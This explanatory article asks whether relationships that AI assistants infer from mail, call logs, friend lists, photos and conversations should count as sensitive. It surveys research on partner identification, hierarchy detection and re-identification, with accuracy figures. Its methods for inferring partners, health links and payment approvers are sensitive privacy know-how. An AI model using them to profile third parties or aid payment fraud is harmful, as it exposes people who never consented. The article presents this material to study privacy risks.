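# Should AI assistants treat inferred relationships as sensitive?

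## What is a derived relational inference?

A derived relational inference is a conclusion about how people relate to each other that someone reaches by combining several records, none of which contains the conclusion. For example, a detective might work out from phone bills that two suspects know each other, or a new employee might notice after a month that nobody in the office orders anything until a particular manager has replied. AI assistants can now draw such conclusions too. An assistant here means a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that answers a user's requests, often with access to the user's mail, files, calendar or the web.

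### The terms

A record is one stored item, such as an email, call entry, contact card or calendar event. Communication metadata is data about a message or call other than its content, such as who contacted whom, when and for how long. Email is a useful example because every message has a header, a block of fields above the text. MIT Media Lab's *Immersion* is a tool that draws a person's network from the headers in their Gmail account, without using subject lines or message bodies. StatsChat's *Email metadata* (2013), a post on a statistics blog, describes trying it on a university account. The small outlying clusters matched particular projects, and within the main cluster the statisticians and epidemiologists formed separate groups.

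A drawing like that is a social graph, a network in which people are points and their relationships or contacts are the lines between them. *Detecting Hierarchical Ties Using Link-Analysis Ranking at Different Levels of Time Granularity* (Kareem, Asker and Papapetrou, 2017) represents the graph as G = (V, Eᶜ, Eˢ, W). V is the set of people, Eᶜ the lines for interactions such as emails, and W the weights on those lines, for instance how many emails passed. Eˢ is a separate set of lines, the pairs (u, v) in which u is v's direct superior. The task is to infer Eˢ from V, Eᶜ and W. The paper tests its method on the mail of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, using entries that held only a sender, a receiver and a weekly count of emails. The program ranks each employee's contacts separately for every week or month, then counts how often each contact lands near the top.

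Tie strength is a number that estimates how close two people are. The sociologist Granovetter introduced the idea in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), defining it as a "probably linear" combination of time spent, emotional intensity, intimacy and reciprocal services. Phone logs don't record emotional intensity, so later studies estimated tie strength from what the logs do record. *Temporal patterns behind the strength of persistent ties* (2017) turns the definition into features of mobile phone records, such as how intensely two people communicate and how their tie sits within the wider network. *Ego Network Structure in Online Social Networks* (2022) concludes that frequency of contact seems to be the best of the measurable indicators, partly because "it is easy to obtain" from logs.

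Granovetter also assumed, in a footnote, that ties are positive and symmetric. Many important office relationships don't fit that assumption. For example, one person may approve another's payments, which is a one-way relationship, or may have stopped speaking to them, which is a negative one. A relational inference is therefore broader than a tie-strength score. It is any conclusion about how people relate, including who trusts, manages, avoids or is close to whom.

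An inference is derived when its conclusion comes from combining pieces of information and appears in no single record. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) sets up groups of AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks), each holding one harmless table. One table matches customer numbers to names, another matches customer numbers to purchases, and a third links products to health conditions through insurance claims. Someone who queries all of them can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one, although none of the tables contains that fact. In the paper's notation, s* = g(Sᴬ), where s* is the sensitive fact, Sᴬ is everything the asker has collected or already knew, and g is the act of combining it. Privacy controls that check one record at a time are difficult to use against such inferences,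 because each record is harmless on its own.

### Ana's mailbox

Ana is a fictional finance clerk whose assistant can see only the headers of her mail. Over six weeks she sends a colleague, Ben, 12 messages with subject lines like "Payment 207", and he sends 10 replies. Reciprocity, the number of replies divided by the number of messages, is 10/12, or about 0.83. Chloe, a director, appears in the copy field in only one week.

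| Week | Ana's messages to Ben | Ben's replies | Messages copied to Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose someone asks the assistant who approves payments. A plausible answer is that Ben does, and that Chloe stands in when he is away. No message contains this answer, so the assistant has to infer it. The subject lines show that the messages concern payments. Ben answers every message in five weeks out of six, so Ana is probably waiting for something from him. Ana copies Chloe only in week 4, when Ben sends nothing. Getting from "replies" to "approves" also takes general knowledge of offices, which is not in the mailbox. A clerk who writes to the same person about every payment usually wants permission. Such knowledge is the "knew beforehand" part of Patil and colleagues' formula, and a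 language model has a great deal of it. A program that only counts messages would have produced just the figure 0.83.

The part of the answer about Ben is better supported than the part about Chloe. It is based on 22 messages, and deleting any one answered exchange barely changes the result (9/11 = 0.82). The part about Chloe is based on two messages, and Ana may instead have copied in a director to complain that Ben had gone quiet. The timestamps help a little. If Chloe was already on the first message of week 4, before Ben had failed to answer anything, planned cover is more likely, but the headers aren't enough to be sure.

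Subject lines are part of the email header, but the sender writes them and they describe the content, which is presumably why MIT's tool leaves them out. Without them, the assistant could still tell that Ana needs something from Ben twice a week and turns to Chloe when he is away, which is most of the inference. Email traffic alone can also reveal rank. *Email as Spectroscopy*, a study of email at HP Labs, mapped the lab's network without any information about its organisation chart, and the map had some similarities to the chart.

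This kind of inference can be wrong. Ana shares a shift rota with another colleague, Dev, and they message each other to hand over work. In the same six weeks, each sends the other 14 messages, nearly all after ten at night. That is more contact than Ana has with Ben, the reciprocity is a perfect 1.00, and the messages are sent at hours when people write to friends and lovers. Any score built from these signs puts Dev at the top of Ana's list. The rota is in a spreadsheet that the assistant has not opened.

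Errors of this type also occur outside invented examples. Wiese, Min and colleagues (2015), in *You Never Call, You Never Write*, reported that call and text logs do not always indicate tie strength. Google describes similar failures in its own product. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes how hundreds of photos at a golf course might lead the company's Gemini assistant to assume that the user loves golf, when the user is there because they love their son, who plays. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, adds the examples of mistaking a mother for a grandmother, labelling a sibling a friend, and suggesting an anniversary dinner for a partner who has left. How often models get relationships right has to be measured, but the Dev case shows that a wrong inference can itself do damage. A false answer about Ana and Dev is office gossip made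 more credible by coming from a computer, and it reads exactly like the true answer about Ben.

### Three things people confuse it with

Most research on privacy and language models concerns memorisation, in which a model repeats something from its training text, such as a phone number or a password. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% concerned memorised training data or protecting users' chats from direct leaks. They argue for a wider view, in which the model is a "data-store" when it repeats memorised data, an "inference engine" when it deduces something from the information in front of it, and a "search engine" when it gathers scattered public facts. Ana's assistant is an inference engine, so its answer would be the same even if a developer had removed every trace of her from the training data.

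Guessing a trait of one person comes closer, because it is an inference. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that language models can infer personal attributes from text given to them, and that anonymising the text did not effectively prevent this. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, retells a case in which GPT-4 worked out that a writer lived in Melbourne from a single online comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". Such conclusions, like the one about John's heart, are derived but not relational. A relationship belongs to at least two people, which makes consent harder. Ana can allow an assistant to read her mail, but nobody has asked Ben or Chloe. The distinction is not always clear, since regular mail to a cancer specialist is a relationship that points to an illness.

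An assistant that repeats a relationship stated in a record is looking it up, not deriving it. For example, it might quote a document from Ana's company that names Ben as approver and Chloe as deputy. Microsoft's *Use the people API to get information about the people most relevant* describes a service, open to other programs, that combines lookup and derivation. It uses organisation-chart links that somebody entered, such as manager and direct report, and also scores people by communication patterns, which nobody entered. A sample result lists the job title "Paralegal" next to a relevance score of 8. A fact can also be hard to find without being derived. Mireshghallah and Li got ChatGPT's research tool to look up the name of someone's pet cat in a comment buried in a web page's code.

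This last distinction is hard to apply in practice. "Ben approves payments" is the same sentence whether the assistant quoted it or inferred it, so a filter that checks only the sentence cannot separate the two cases.

### Why the question arises now

Twenty years ago, a colleague with access to Ana's headers could have worked out the same relationships in an afternoon. Immersion would have mapped them, though someone would still have had to interpret the map. Now companies have connected assistants to the systems that hold these records, and the assistants interpret them.

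In early 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* described an "AI Inbox" that identifies a user's most important contacts from how often they email, the contact list and "relationships it can infer from message content". Paying subscribers can also get answers to questions about their inbox. The same month, Google let US subscribers connect Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and Venkatachary gives "mapping familial relationships" as an example of what the newer model does better. In February, Barnes's *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* (2026) announced that some of the Gmail features were coming to employers.

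Microsoft has gone at least as far in office software. Its Copilot assistant runs on a layer called Work IQ, which, according to Patton (2026) in *A closer look at Work IQ*, helps it learn how often people collaborate and "who they work with and for". Microsoft's *Announcing the new Work IQ APIs* set June 16, 2026 as the date for offering that layer to agents that customers build, and advertised it as "intelligence you can't get from the data alone", which is very close to the definition of "derived".

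In Northeastern University's *The five crucial ways LLMs can endanger your privacy*, Tianshi Li, one of the two researchers who counted the privacy papers, points out that these systems retrieve and combine information much faster than humans can, and that malicious users can exploit this speed.

### Who has a stake

Ana, the user, has the most obvious interest in the answer because she wants to know who can release an urgent payment while Ben is on holiday. Someone who takes over her job will want this information even more. Ben, Chloe and Dev are third parties, meaning the answer concerns them but they are neither the user nor the company running the assistant. Third parties are common. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) reports on a system that generated inferences from study participants' phones. About 70% of the inferences concerned the phone's owner,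 and another 23.9% concerned either the owner or someone close to them.

The employer usually controls the mailbox. It wants clerks, but not thieves, to find approvers quickly, and it may be tempted to ask which of its staff have fallen out. The operator, the company that runs the assistant, takes the blame both for leaks and for refusals that make the product useless. An outsider has no right to any of this information but may have hijacked Ana's account, or may be piecing together the same picture from public pages. Knowing that Ben approves payments and Chloe covers for him would give an outsider much of what they need to fake a payment request.

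So answering yes or no to "are inferred relationships sensitive?" settles very little. Yes would leave Ana stuck on a deadline, while no would give anyone using her account the same help she gets. It is more useful to ask which rule an assistant should follow, given who is asking, whom the answer concerns and which records it came from. An operator could let the assistant answer freely, require it to show its evidence and its doubts, limit it to relationships the asker could already see, or have it refuse to draw certain conclusions. The effects on Ana, Ben and the thief would depend on the rule.

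## How much do communication records reveal about relationships?

Researchers were inferring relationships from phone logs and friend lists more than a decade before assistants could read a mailbox. Their programs mostly counted calls, compared times and measured the shape of networks. The programs lacked the general knowledge that let Ana's assistant infer "approves" from "replies", so their results suggest how much someone with modest tools can learn from the records alone.

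### From phone numbers to names

In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Officials answered that the records contained no conversations and no names. That November Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler, computer scientists at Stanford University, began testing how much such records could reveal. Volunteers installed an Android app called MetaPhone, which sent the researchers each volunteer's call and text logs and some details from their Facebook profile. The logs showed the other party's number and the time, direction and length of each call or text. The researchers published early findings on a blog and the final ones, with John Mitchell, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016. By then, 823 adults had contributed 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts, according to *The secret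 things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016).

A phone number reveals little about a relationship until someone links it to a name. In *MetaPhone*, Mutchler (2013) describes looking up 5,000 randomly chosen numbers from the logs in three free directories (Yelp, Google Places and Facebook), which identified 27.1% of them. The researchers then took 100 numbers and identified 60 with under an hour of Google searching, 73 after adding the free directories, and 91 after adding Intelius, a cheap consumer lookup service. The final paper repeated the exercise on 30,000 numbers. Akpan reports that the free directories identified 32%, and that the rate was 82% after a $19.95 records service and 70 minutes of searching. An assistant reading a mailbox can skip this step, because email headers usually include names.

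Mutchler also looked at whom people had called. At that stage, 546 participants had been in contact with 33,688 numbers, and the researchers could identify only 6,107 (18%), using Yelp and Google Places. Even so, 57% of participants had at least one call with a health service, 10% with a legal service and 8% with a religious organisation. These are also relationships, between a person and an institution, and some are hard to misread. One participant had long calls with cardiologists, a short one with a medical laboratory, calls from a pharmacy, and brief calls to the reporting hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers confirmed the heart condition from public sources. They also confirmed that another participant owned a rifle.

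The researchers did not check their inferences in the most sensitive cases. One woman had a long early-morning call with her sister, called the local Planned Parenthood clinic several times two days later, and called it again over the following weeks. Most readers will infer that she had an abortion, and the first call makes that inference more persuasive because it looks as if she was confiding in her sister. The researchers reasonably chose not to ask her, so the inference in the most alarming example remains untested.

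The researchers could check their inferences about religion because the app collected participants' religion from Facebook. Fifteen participants had both a clear religious status on their profile (atheism counted) and phone contact with a religious organisation. The researchers assumed that people belonged to the religion whose organisations they called most, and they were right for 11 of the 15, or 73%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 89%.

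### Finding someone's partner

The researchers also used the Facebook profiles to check their program's answers about romance. Mutchler split the problem into two questions, whether a person has a partner and which phone number belongs to that partner.

To infer whether someone had a partner, the researchers started with participants who gave a relationship status on Facebook and summarized each person's call and text patterns, such as the number and length of their calls. The program then assigned a new person a status based on the five participants with the most similar patterns. On a cautious setting, it identified about six in ten people with partners and mislabelled relatively few single people. On a bolder setting, it identified more than eight in ten, but also labelled one in three single people as having a partner. Only about a quarter of the Facebook statuses behind these figures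 were visible to strangers, so the program often inferred something people had kept from the public.

Identifying the partner's number was much easier. It was the most called number for over 60% of people with partners and the most texted for over 70%. Akpan gives the final paper's figures as 80% using calls and 76% using texts.

These rates are less impressive when combined, as they would have to be for an assistant to answer "who is Dev seeing?" Suppose 40 people in 100 are single. The bold setting flags about 48 of the 60 who have partners and about 13 of the 40 who don't, for a total of 61. If the most-called number is then right for 80% of the 48, the program names the correct partner for about 38 of the 61 people it flags, or 63%. It gives a wrong name for the other 23, 13 of whom have no partner. This rough calculation treats the two steps as independent, but an inference that combines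 two steps will generally be less reliable than either step alone.

### The shape of a network

Friend lists, like frequency of contact, can offer clues to relationships. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013) tested how well a program could identify someone's partner from friend lists alone. Backstrom worked at Facebook, and they used data from about 1.3 million randomly chosen Facebook users aged 20 or over who had between 50 and 2,000 friends and listed a partner. They gave the program each user's friends and the links among those friends, but hid which friend was the partner.

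The obvious way to identify a user's partner is to pick the friend who shares the most mutual friends with the user. This number, which network researchers call embeddedness, had long been the standard sign of a strong tie. It found the partner 24.7% of the time, compared with at most 2% for a random guess. But it systematically favors people from groups where nearly everyone knows each other, such as colleagues or university classmates, who share many mutual friends without being close. A spouse may share fewer mutual friends with the user, but those friends are people from separate parts of the user's life, such as a sister, a manager and an old classmate who have never met.

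Backstrom and Kleinberg turned this idea into a measure called dispersion. Take a user u and a friend v, and let C be the set of their mutual friends. Then

disp(u, v) = Σ d(s, t), added up over all pairs s, t in C.

Here d(s, t) equals 1 if s and t are not friends and have no friend in common within u's network apart from u and v, and 0 otherwise. Dispersion therefore counts the pairs of mutual friends who are connected only through u and v. Dividing it by the embeddedness, emb(u, v), gives normalised dispersion, so that a friend from a large cluster does not score highly just because of the cluster's size.

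As a small example, Ana has six contacts. Her colleagues Ben, Chloe, Dev and Gita all know each other. The other two are her sister, Rosa, and her partner, Sam. Sam knows Rosa and has met Ben and Chloe.

| Contact | Friends shared with Ana | Embeddedness | Dispersion | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | Ben, Chloe, Rosa | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Ben | Chloe, Dev, Gita, Sam | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | Ben, Dev, Gita, Sam | 4 | 0 | 0 |
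| Dev | Ben, Chloe, Gita | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gita | Ben, Chloe, Dev | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rosa | Sam | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ben or Chloe would score highest on embeddedness. Sam scores highest on dispersion, because Rosa is connected to Ben and Chloe only through Ana and Sam. Dev scores zero on dispersion, so using the shape of the network corrects the mistake in the message count, which put him at the top of Ana's list because of the shift rota.

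But the method is also fragile in a network this small. If Sam had never met Chloe, Sam and Ana would have only Ben and Rosa as mutual contacts, and Sam's score would fall to 1/2. Ben would become the only link, apart from Ana, between Sam and the three other colleagues, and his score would rise to 3/4. The program would then identify Ben, who approves Ana's payments, as her partner. Real networks are larger (the average in the study had 291 people), so one missing link should matter less.

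The best version of the measure gives extra weight to mutual friends who themselves score highly. Every friend starts with a value x of 1, and the program repeatedly replaces each friend's value with

x_v = [Σ x_w² + 2 Σ d(s, t) x_s x_t] / emb(u, v),

where w runs over the mutual friends and s, t over pairs of them. After one round Sam's value is (3 + 2 × 2)/3 = 2.33 and everyone else's is 1, which is the same ranking as before. Later rounds start to take account of who the mutual friends are. Three rounds worked best, and the researchers called the result recursive dispersion. They compared it with embeddedness and with two signs of actual interaction, the number of photos in which two people appear together and the number of times the user had viewed the friend's profile. The figures are the percentage of users for whom the top-ranked friend was the partner.

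| Status on Facebook | Embeddedness | Recursive dispersion | Shared photos | Profile views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.7 | 50.6 | 41.5 | 30.1 |
| Married | 32.1 | 60.7 | 44.9 | 21.0 |
| Engaged | 17.9 | 44.6 | 44.2 | 39.1 |
| In a relationship | 13.2 | 34.4 | 34.7 | 44.1 |

Half the time, a list of friends is enough to identify someone's partner. The method works best on settled couples, since it takes time for two people to meet each other's families and colleagues. Profile views are a better sign of a new romance. A program that combined 120 measures of network shape and interaction found the partner 70.5% of the time. Combining records helped here, as it did when Patil and colleagues' agents combined harmless tables.

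When recursive dispersion failed to identify the partner, it often ranked a relative first. The top-ranked person was either the partner or a family member 68.8% of the time. Mistaking a relative for a partner is a near miss statistically, but it would still matter if an assistant told a user's employer that she was romantically involved with her brother.

Network shape was much less useful for predicting whether a person had a partner at all. In a separate sample of about 129,000 users, always guessing that a user had a partner would have been right 59.8% of the time, and using the network measures raised this only to 61.6%. Predictions based on age, gender, country and time on the site were right 67.9% of the time. Backstrom and Kleinberg had expected something like this, because single people also have relatives and old friends who know people from several parts of their lives.

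They also found that, among roughly 400,000 users who listed themselves as "in a relationship", those whose partner the program failed to pick out were more likely to be listed as single 60 days later. For relationships less than a year old, the difference was about 50%. A friend list can therefore contain a weak hint that a couple will separate, which the couple haven't announced and may not know themselves. But this pattern is an average, and it would be a very poor basis for telling any particular person that their relationship was in trouble.

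### Family, friends and colleagues

Most of the relationships in a mailbox aren't romantic. In *Lengthy Early Morning Instant Messages Reveal More Than You Think*, Kqiku and Reinhardt (2023) tested whether metadata could be used to sort all of a person's contacts into family, friends, colleagues and acquaintances. The study partly replicates their earlier one and adds chat messages. For about four weeks, an app recorded the metadata of calls, texts and emails for 25 people in European countries, aged 18 to 65. For 15 of them, it also covered chats on WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, Telegram and Threema. Chat apps don't offer this data to other programs, so the researchers read it off the screen through an Android feature meant for people with disabilities. Afterwards, the participants labelled 2,499 of their contacts.

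These labels are more reliable than a Facebook status because the people in the relationships supplied them. The program reached an F-measure of 79.4% on the four categories. The F-measure combines the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Always guessing the largest category would have been right for 42% of the contacts. Separating family from everyone else was easier, at 89.6%.

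The counts help explain why this works. Participants exchanged about 59 calls, texts and emails with each family member over the study and about 25 with each friend, but only about 7 with each colleague or acquaintance. Email went mostly to colleagues and acquaintances, and chat mostly to friends and family. Adding chat metadata raised the F-measure by only 1.4%, though the researchers had expected it to help a lot. Calls, texts and emails apparently contained most of the information already, which suggests that blocking an assistant from one app would protect information about relationships less than people might hope.

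Eagle, Pentland and Lazer had done something similar in 2009 with 94 people at MIT, whose phones recorded calls and when other participants' phones were nearby. The researchers could infer 95% of the friendships that participants reported. Being in the same place is informative even without a phone log. Crandall and colleagues used about 38 million photos that some half a million people had posted on the photo-sharing site Flickr, many of them stamped with a time and place. They checked how often two users had been in the same area at about the same time and whether the two were friends on the site. *Group Colocation Behavior in Technological Social Networks*, a later study of groups who meet, summarizes their result as showing that even a few such coincidences strongly predict a social link. This is fairly directly relevant to assistants, since a calendar or photo library records who was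 where and when.

Wuchty and Uzzi (2011), in *Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps*, compared email logs with the contacts people named as significant. They started from the premise that a person's real network is only the part of their contacts who provide help or resources they couldn't get elsewhere. They tested three common ways of identifying those contacts from the volume and reciprocity of email, and also found that the timing of replies differed along the ties people had named. Ana's table in the last section showed how many replies Ben sent but not how quickly he sent them. A clerk who gets an answer within minutes from one colleague and within days from another has a different relationship with each, even if both send the same number of replies.

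### People who shared nothing

The volunteers in MetaPhone agreed to take part, but the people they called did not, and the number of people exposed this way grows quickly.

Mutchler studied the call graph, the social graph formed by everyone's calls. Under the rules at the time, NSA analysts could start from one suspect's number and move outward by up to three "hops", first to people the suspect had called, then to people those people had called, and so on. Over 90% of the study's participants belonged to a single connected piece of the graph, and on average over 65% of participants were within four hops of any given one. The researchers had expected hundreds of separate pieces, because only one pair of participants had ever called each other. Participants were connected mainly because many people call the same numbers. T-Mobile's voicemail line alone linked 17.5% of them, and Skype, FedEx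 and telephone spammers linked more.

Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* reports that roughly 25,000 people are within two hops of a suspect. Akpan reports 20 million for three hops. Nearly all of those links are useless as evidence of a relationship, since two people who have both phoned FedEx don't know each other as a result. An assistant that looks for "people connected to Ana" through shared contacts will run into the same problem with newsletters, payroll systems and the IT helpdesk, and it needs to discard these widely shared contacts before drawing any conclusion.

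Less obviously, people's contacts can also reveal who they are. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) studied 35 weeks of call and text logs from 43,606 customers of a mobile carrier, with codes in place of names. They imagined an attacker who has 15 weeks of these coded logs, plus one later week of activity for a known person, and wants to find that person's record among the coded ones.

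The researchers trained a neural network to turn one week of a person's contacts into a list of numbers, a kind of behavioural fingerprint. For each training example they took a fingerprint h, another fingerprint h⁺ from the same person in a different period, and a fingerprint h⁻ from somebody else. The network learned by reducing

max(0, ‖h − h⁺‖ − ‖h − h⁻‖ + λ),

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two fingerprints and λ is a fixed margin. The loss is zero only when the same person's two weeks lie closer together than two different people's weeks do, by at least λ. To identify someone, the attacker computes the fingerprint of the known week and picks the nearest one in the coded logs.

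With only the target's own calls and texts, the method identified the right person 14.7% of the time. When the attacker could also see the interactions of the target's contacts, the figure rose to 52.4%, and the right person was among the ten closest matches 77.2% of the time. Adding the interactions of those contacts' contacts raised the figure only to 56.7%. Because people's habits changed slowly, the method still identified 24% of them after 20 weeks. Creţu and colleagues ran a similar test on Bluetooth records of physical proximity for more than 500 people and matched 26% of them from direct encounters alone.

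Most of the increase from 14.7% to 52.4% comes from data about other people. The experiment doesn't infer relationships, and the attacker needs a week of logs on the target, which most nosy colleagues don't have. But it casts doubt on whether an assistant can protect people by describing their relationships without naming them. A reader who knows a little about who works with whom may be able to identify the people in "Employee 4 always defers to employee 9."

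A social network can also infer relationships between people who never joined it. Members often upload their email address books, so the company learns which non-members they know. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) combined this information with confirmed links among members. They could deduce a substantial proportion of the relationships between non-members known to the same member. The method still worked when they assumed that few people had joined and few members had shared their contacts.

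The logic is similar to that of dispersion. If Ana and two other people in her office all have Ben and Chloe in their address books, then Ben and Chloe probably know each other, even though neither has signed up for anything. But if the only person who knows both is someone with a very large number of contacts, the shared contact is weak evidence that they know each other.

Relationships in turn reveal other facts about people. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review, describes a model that predicted where people lived from their friends' addresses and placed 69.1% of them within 25 miles. Someone can therefore keep their address private and still have their approximate location inferred through their friends. A third party like Ben gets only partial protection by declining to connect his mailbox to an assistant, because his colleagues' mailboxes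 also contain his conversations with them.

### Missing evidence on trust and authority

The final MetaPhone paper, in a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2016), describes its sample as a "small and unrepresentative dataset" that was hard to obtain but easy to compute on. People who volunteer for a privacy study are an unusual group, and many other projects rely on students. For example, *Measuring social integration and tie strength with smartphone and survey data* used a Danish phone study that invited 3,329 undergraduates at one technical university. Of these, 979 agreed to take part and 737 provided usable data. Newer datasets are richer but no more representative. *Temporal dynamics of the friendship paradox in a smartphone communication network* uses more than 60 million communication records from 692 students at the University of Notre Dame, who also listed up to 20 people they spent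 time with in each of eight surveys. Those lists would be a good test of relational inference, though the paper uses the data for a different question.

The samples of 1.3 million Facebook users and 43,606 phone customers are large, but Backstrom and Kleinberg's Facebook sample contains only people who announced their relationships. The people with the most to lose from an inference are those who didn't, such as someone having an affair or someone whose family would reject their partner. Dispersion would probably do badly on them, since a secret partner has not met their family and colleagues. Call counts might do rather well, because secret couples still phone each other. These studies could not test either guess, since a hidden relationship has no public label to check against.

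The studies are also limited by their labels, "friend", "family", "colleague" and "married", which are categories that people will tick on a form. A program that labelled Ben, Chloe and Dev as Ana's colleagues would score three out of three, but a thief could not learn from those labels who can release a payment. The closest work on authority is the research on formal rank in email at Enron and HP Labs, described in the last section. Formal rank is not the same as trust, and an approver may be junior to the person whose payments they approve. There is even less research on broken relationships, apart from the finding about couples who later listed themselves as single.

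The evidence is therefore strongest for close personal ties, where frequent contact and overlapping social circles are both clearly visible in the records, and weakest for the office relationships that an assistant's users are most likely to ask about.

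## How well do language models infer relationships?

Most of the programs in the last section had to learn from labelled examples, but a language model needs only a question in plain English. It can also use material those programs ignored, such as the words of a message, the title of a calendar entry or a photograph, and it gives its reasons in sentences. Staab and colleagues first demonstrated this by having models infer facts about individuals.

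Language models are good at combining stated relationships. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 11 freely downloadable models short texts that stated two relationships among three people or things, such as family ties or relative ages, then asked about a relationship that followed from them. The larger models reliably answered most kinds of question, even when the names were unfamiliar. So if Ana's emails include statements that Chloe manages Ben and Ben manages Ana, a model should easily infer that Chloe ranks above Ana. But most records don't state relationships, so a model has to guess them from limited evidence.

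### Guesses from people's own phones

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* is the largest test on people's real data. The researchers paid 465 American adults $15 each to install an app called PRIVA-SEE on their own phones. They designed it to imitate what an advertising company could do with ordinary phone permissions. The app read contacts, calendar entries, the phone's current location and, on iPhones, reminders. It also collected ten photos, favouring screenshots and photos from folders with names like "private" or "secret".

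The researchers used two of Meta's 2024 Llama models to infer relationships, one for text and one for photos. They reduced each contact card to an area code, a name and the organisation field. They kept that field because people often use it to note how they know someone, as in "John Smith, Tinder", a kind of note that call logs don't contain.

The models drafted inferences separately for each type of data. A further step picked the five inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate, and the participant rated each one.

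| Participant's rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

About two in three of the system's guesses were at least roughly right. These were its five best guesses per person, so a full list of everything the models inferred would probably be less accurate. But the app used only ten photos and about three minutes of computing time per person, so the researchers expect a large company to do better.

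Romantic, family or social relationships were the subject of 263 inferences (11.3%). The 23.9% that concerned the user or someone close to them often used that wording, which makes an inference much easier to get right. For example, the app found a rheumatology centre among one participant's contacts and concluded that "you or someone close to you" had a condition related to rheumatoid arthritis. That is true if the patient is the participant, a parent, a spouse or a good friend. An assistant that had to name the patient would be wrong more often. The researchers don't report accuracy separately for relationship inferences, so the overall 48.8% may overstate or understate it.

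According to participants' comments on the errors, 11.9% of the inaccuracies attached a true fact to the wrong person. For example, the app inferred one participant's personal connection to a horse from a photo of someone standing next to it, but that person was the participant's daughter. Another 4.5% confused how two people were related, and 3.5% assumed that the user was closer to someone than they were. The app also got the timing wrong in 18.7% of cases, for instance by describing an involvement that had ended. Timing mistakes are serious for relationships because an ex-husband and a husband leave much the same records.

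Some of the correct inferences were about people who had never heard of the study. For example, the app inferred from a calendar entry containing only a name and the word "Ultrasound" that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant.

### Photographs and conversations

A language model can make a fairly good guess at two people's relationship from a single photo. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) describes a tool that edits revealing details out of photos before people share them. To find out what models could infer from photos, the researchers gave four commercial models 454 photos with 1,109 marked pairs of people and asked them to label each pair as friends, family, a couple, professional, commercial or unrelated. Accuracy ranged from 67.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while always answering "professional" would have scored 36%.

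This is real skill, but the labels came from annotators, not the people in the photos. A model scores well by matching an outside viewer's judgment, so a photo of two colleagues who are secretly a couple would count as "professional". Only 37 of the pairs were couples, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how well models identify couples.

When the tool anonymised the two faces, accuracy fell to between 4.1% and 5.8%, below the 21% a model would have got by always answering "no relationship". The edited faces therefore seem to have led the models to give wrong answers or none, even though clothes, furniture and posture were still visible, and the drop probably overstates how much of the evidence was in the faces.

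Models do much worse once researchers control what people are talking about. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models from seven companies on 20-second clips of 96 pairs of people, half of which already knew each other. Every pair discussed the same kind of icebreaker question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic did not reveal which pairs knew each other. The best model was 56.2% accurate from a transcript, which is not reliably better than chance, and 66.7% accurate from audio or video. Groups of human raters, voting by majority, were 51.0% accurate from text, 63.5% from audio and 71.9% from video.

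The best audio model was also heavily biased towards answering that people were strangers. It correctly identified 94% of the strangers but only 40% of the pairs who knew each other. Another model labelled every pair as familiar. Two assistants with the same accuracy could therefore make quite different errors in an office, with one missing most friendships and the other reporting friendships that don't exist.

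Longer and freer conversations helped less than one might expect. Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are They to Each Other?*, used 607 recorded conversations from the same collection. From transcripts, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether two people knew each other 67.7% of the time. Always answering "familiar" would have been right 72.7% of the time. For pairs who knew each other, the model named the type of relationship correctly 42.6% of the time, and it identified only 2 of the 102 family pairs.

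| Test | What the model had to judge | Result | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Six types, from a photo | 67.5–73.1% | 36% |
| Girard and colleagues | Acquainted or not, best model on text | 56.2% | 50% |
| Girard and colleagues | Acquainted or not, best model on audio or video | 66.7% | 50% |
| Guan and colleagues | Acquainted or not, from a transcript | 67.7% | 72.7% |
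| Guan and colleagues | Type of relationship, from a transcript | 42.6% | 61.9% |

The comparison with a constant answer is a bit harsh, because always answering "friends" would never identify a couple, and the models identified some. Having several copies of the model compete and judge one another's answers raised the last figure to 46.0%. Human readers also struggled with a sample of 50 of these conversations. They named the type of relationship correctly only 29.6% of the time, compared with 48.7% for GPT-5 mini, and often disagreed with each other.

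None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But more reasoning did not help GPT-5.4, which named the type of relationship correctly 41.4% of the time on its standard setting and 25.5% on its most intensive one. Guan and colleagues suspect that the task depends much more on picking up many faint signals across a conversation than on long chains of deduction.

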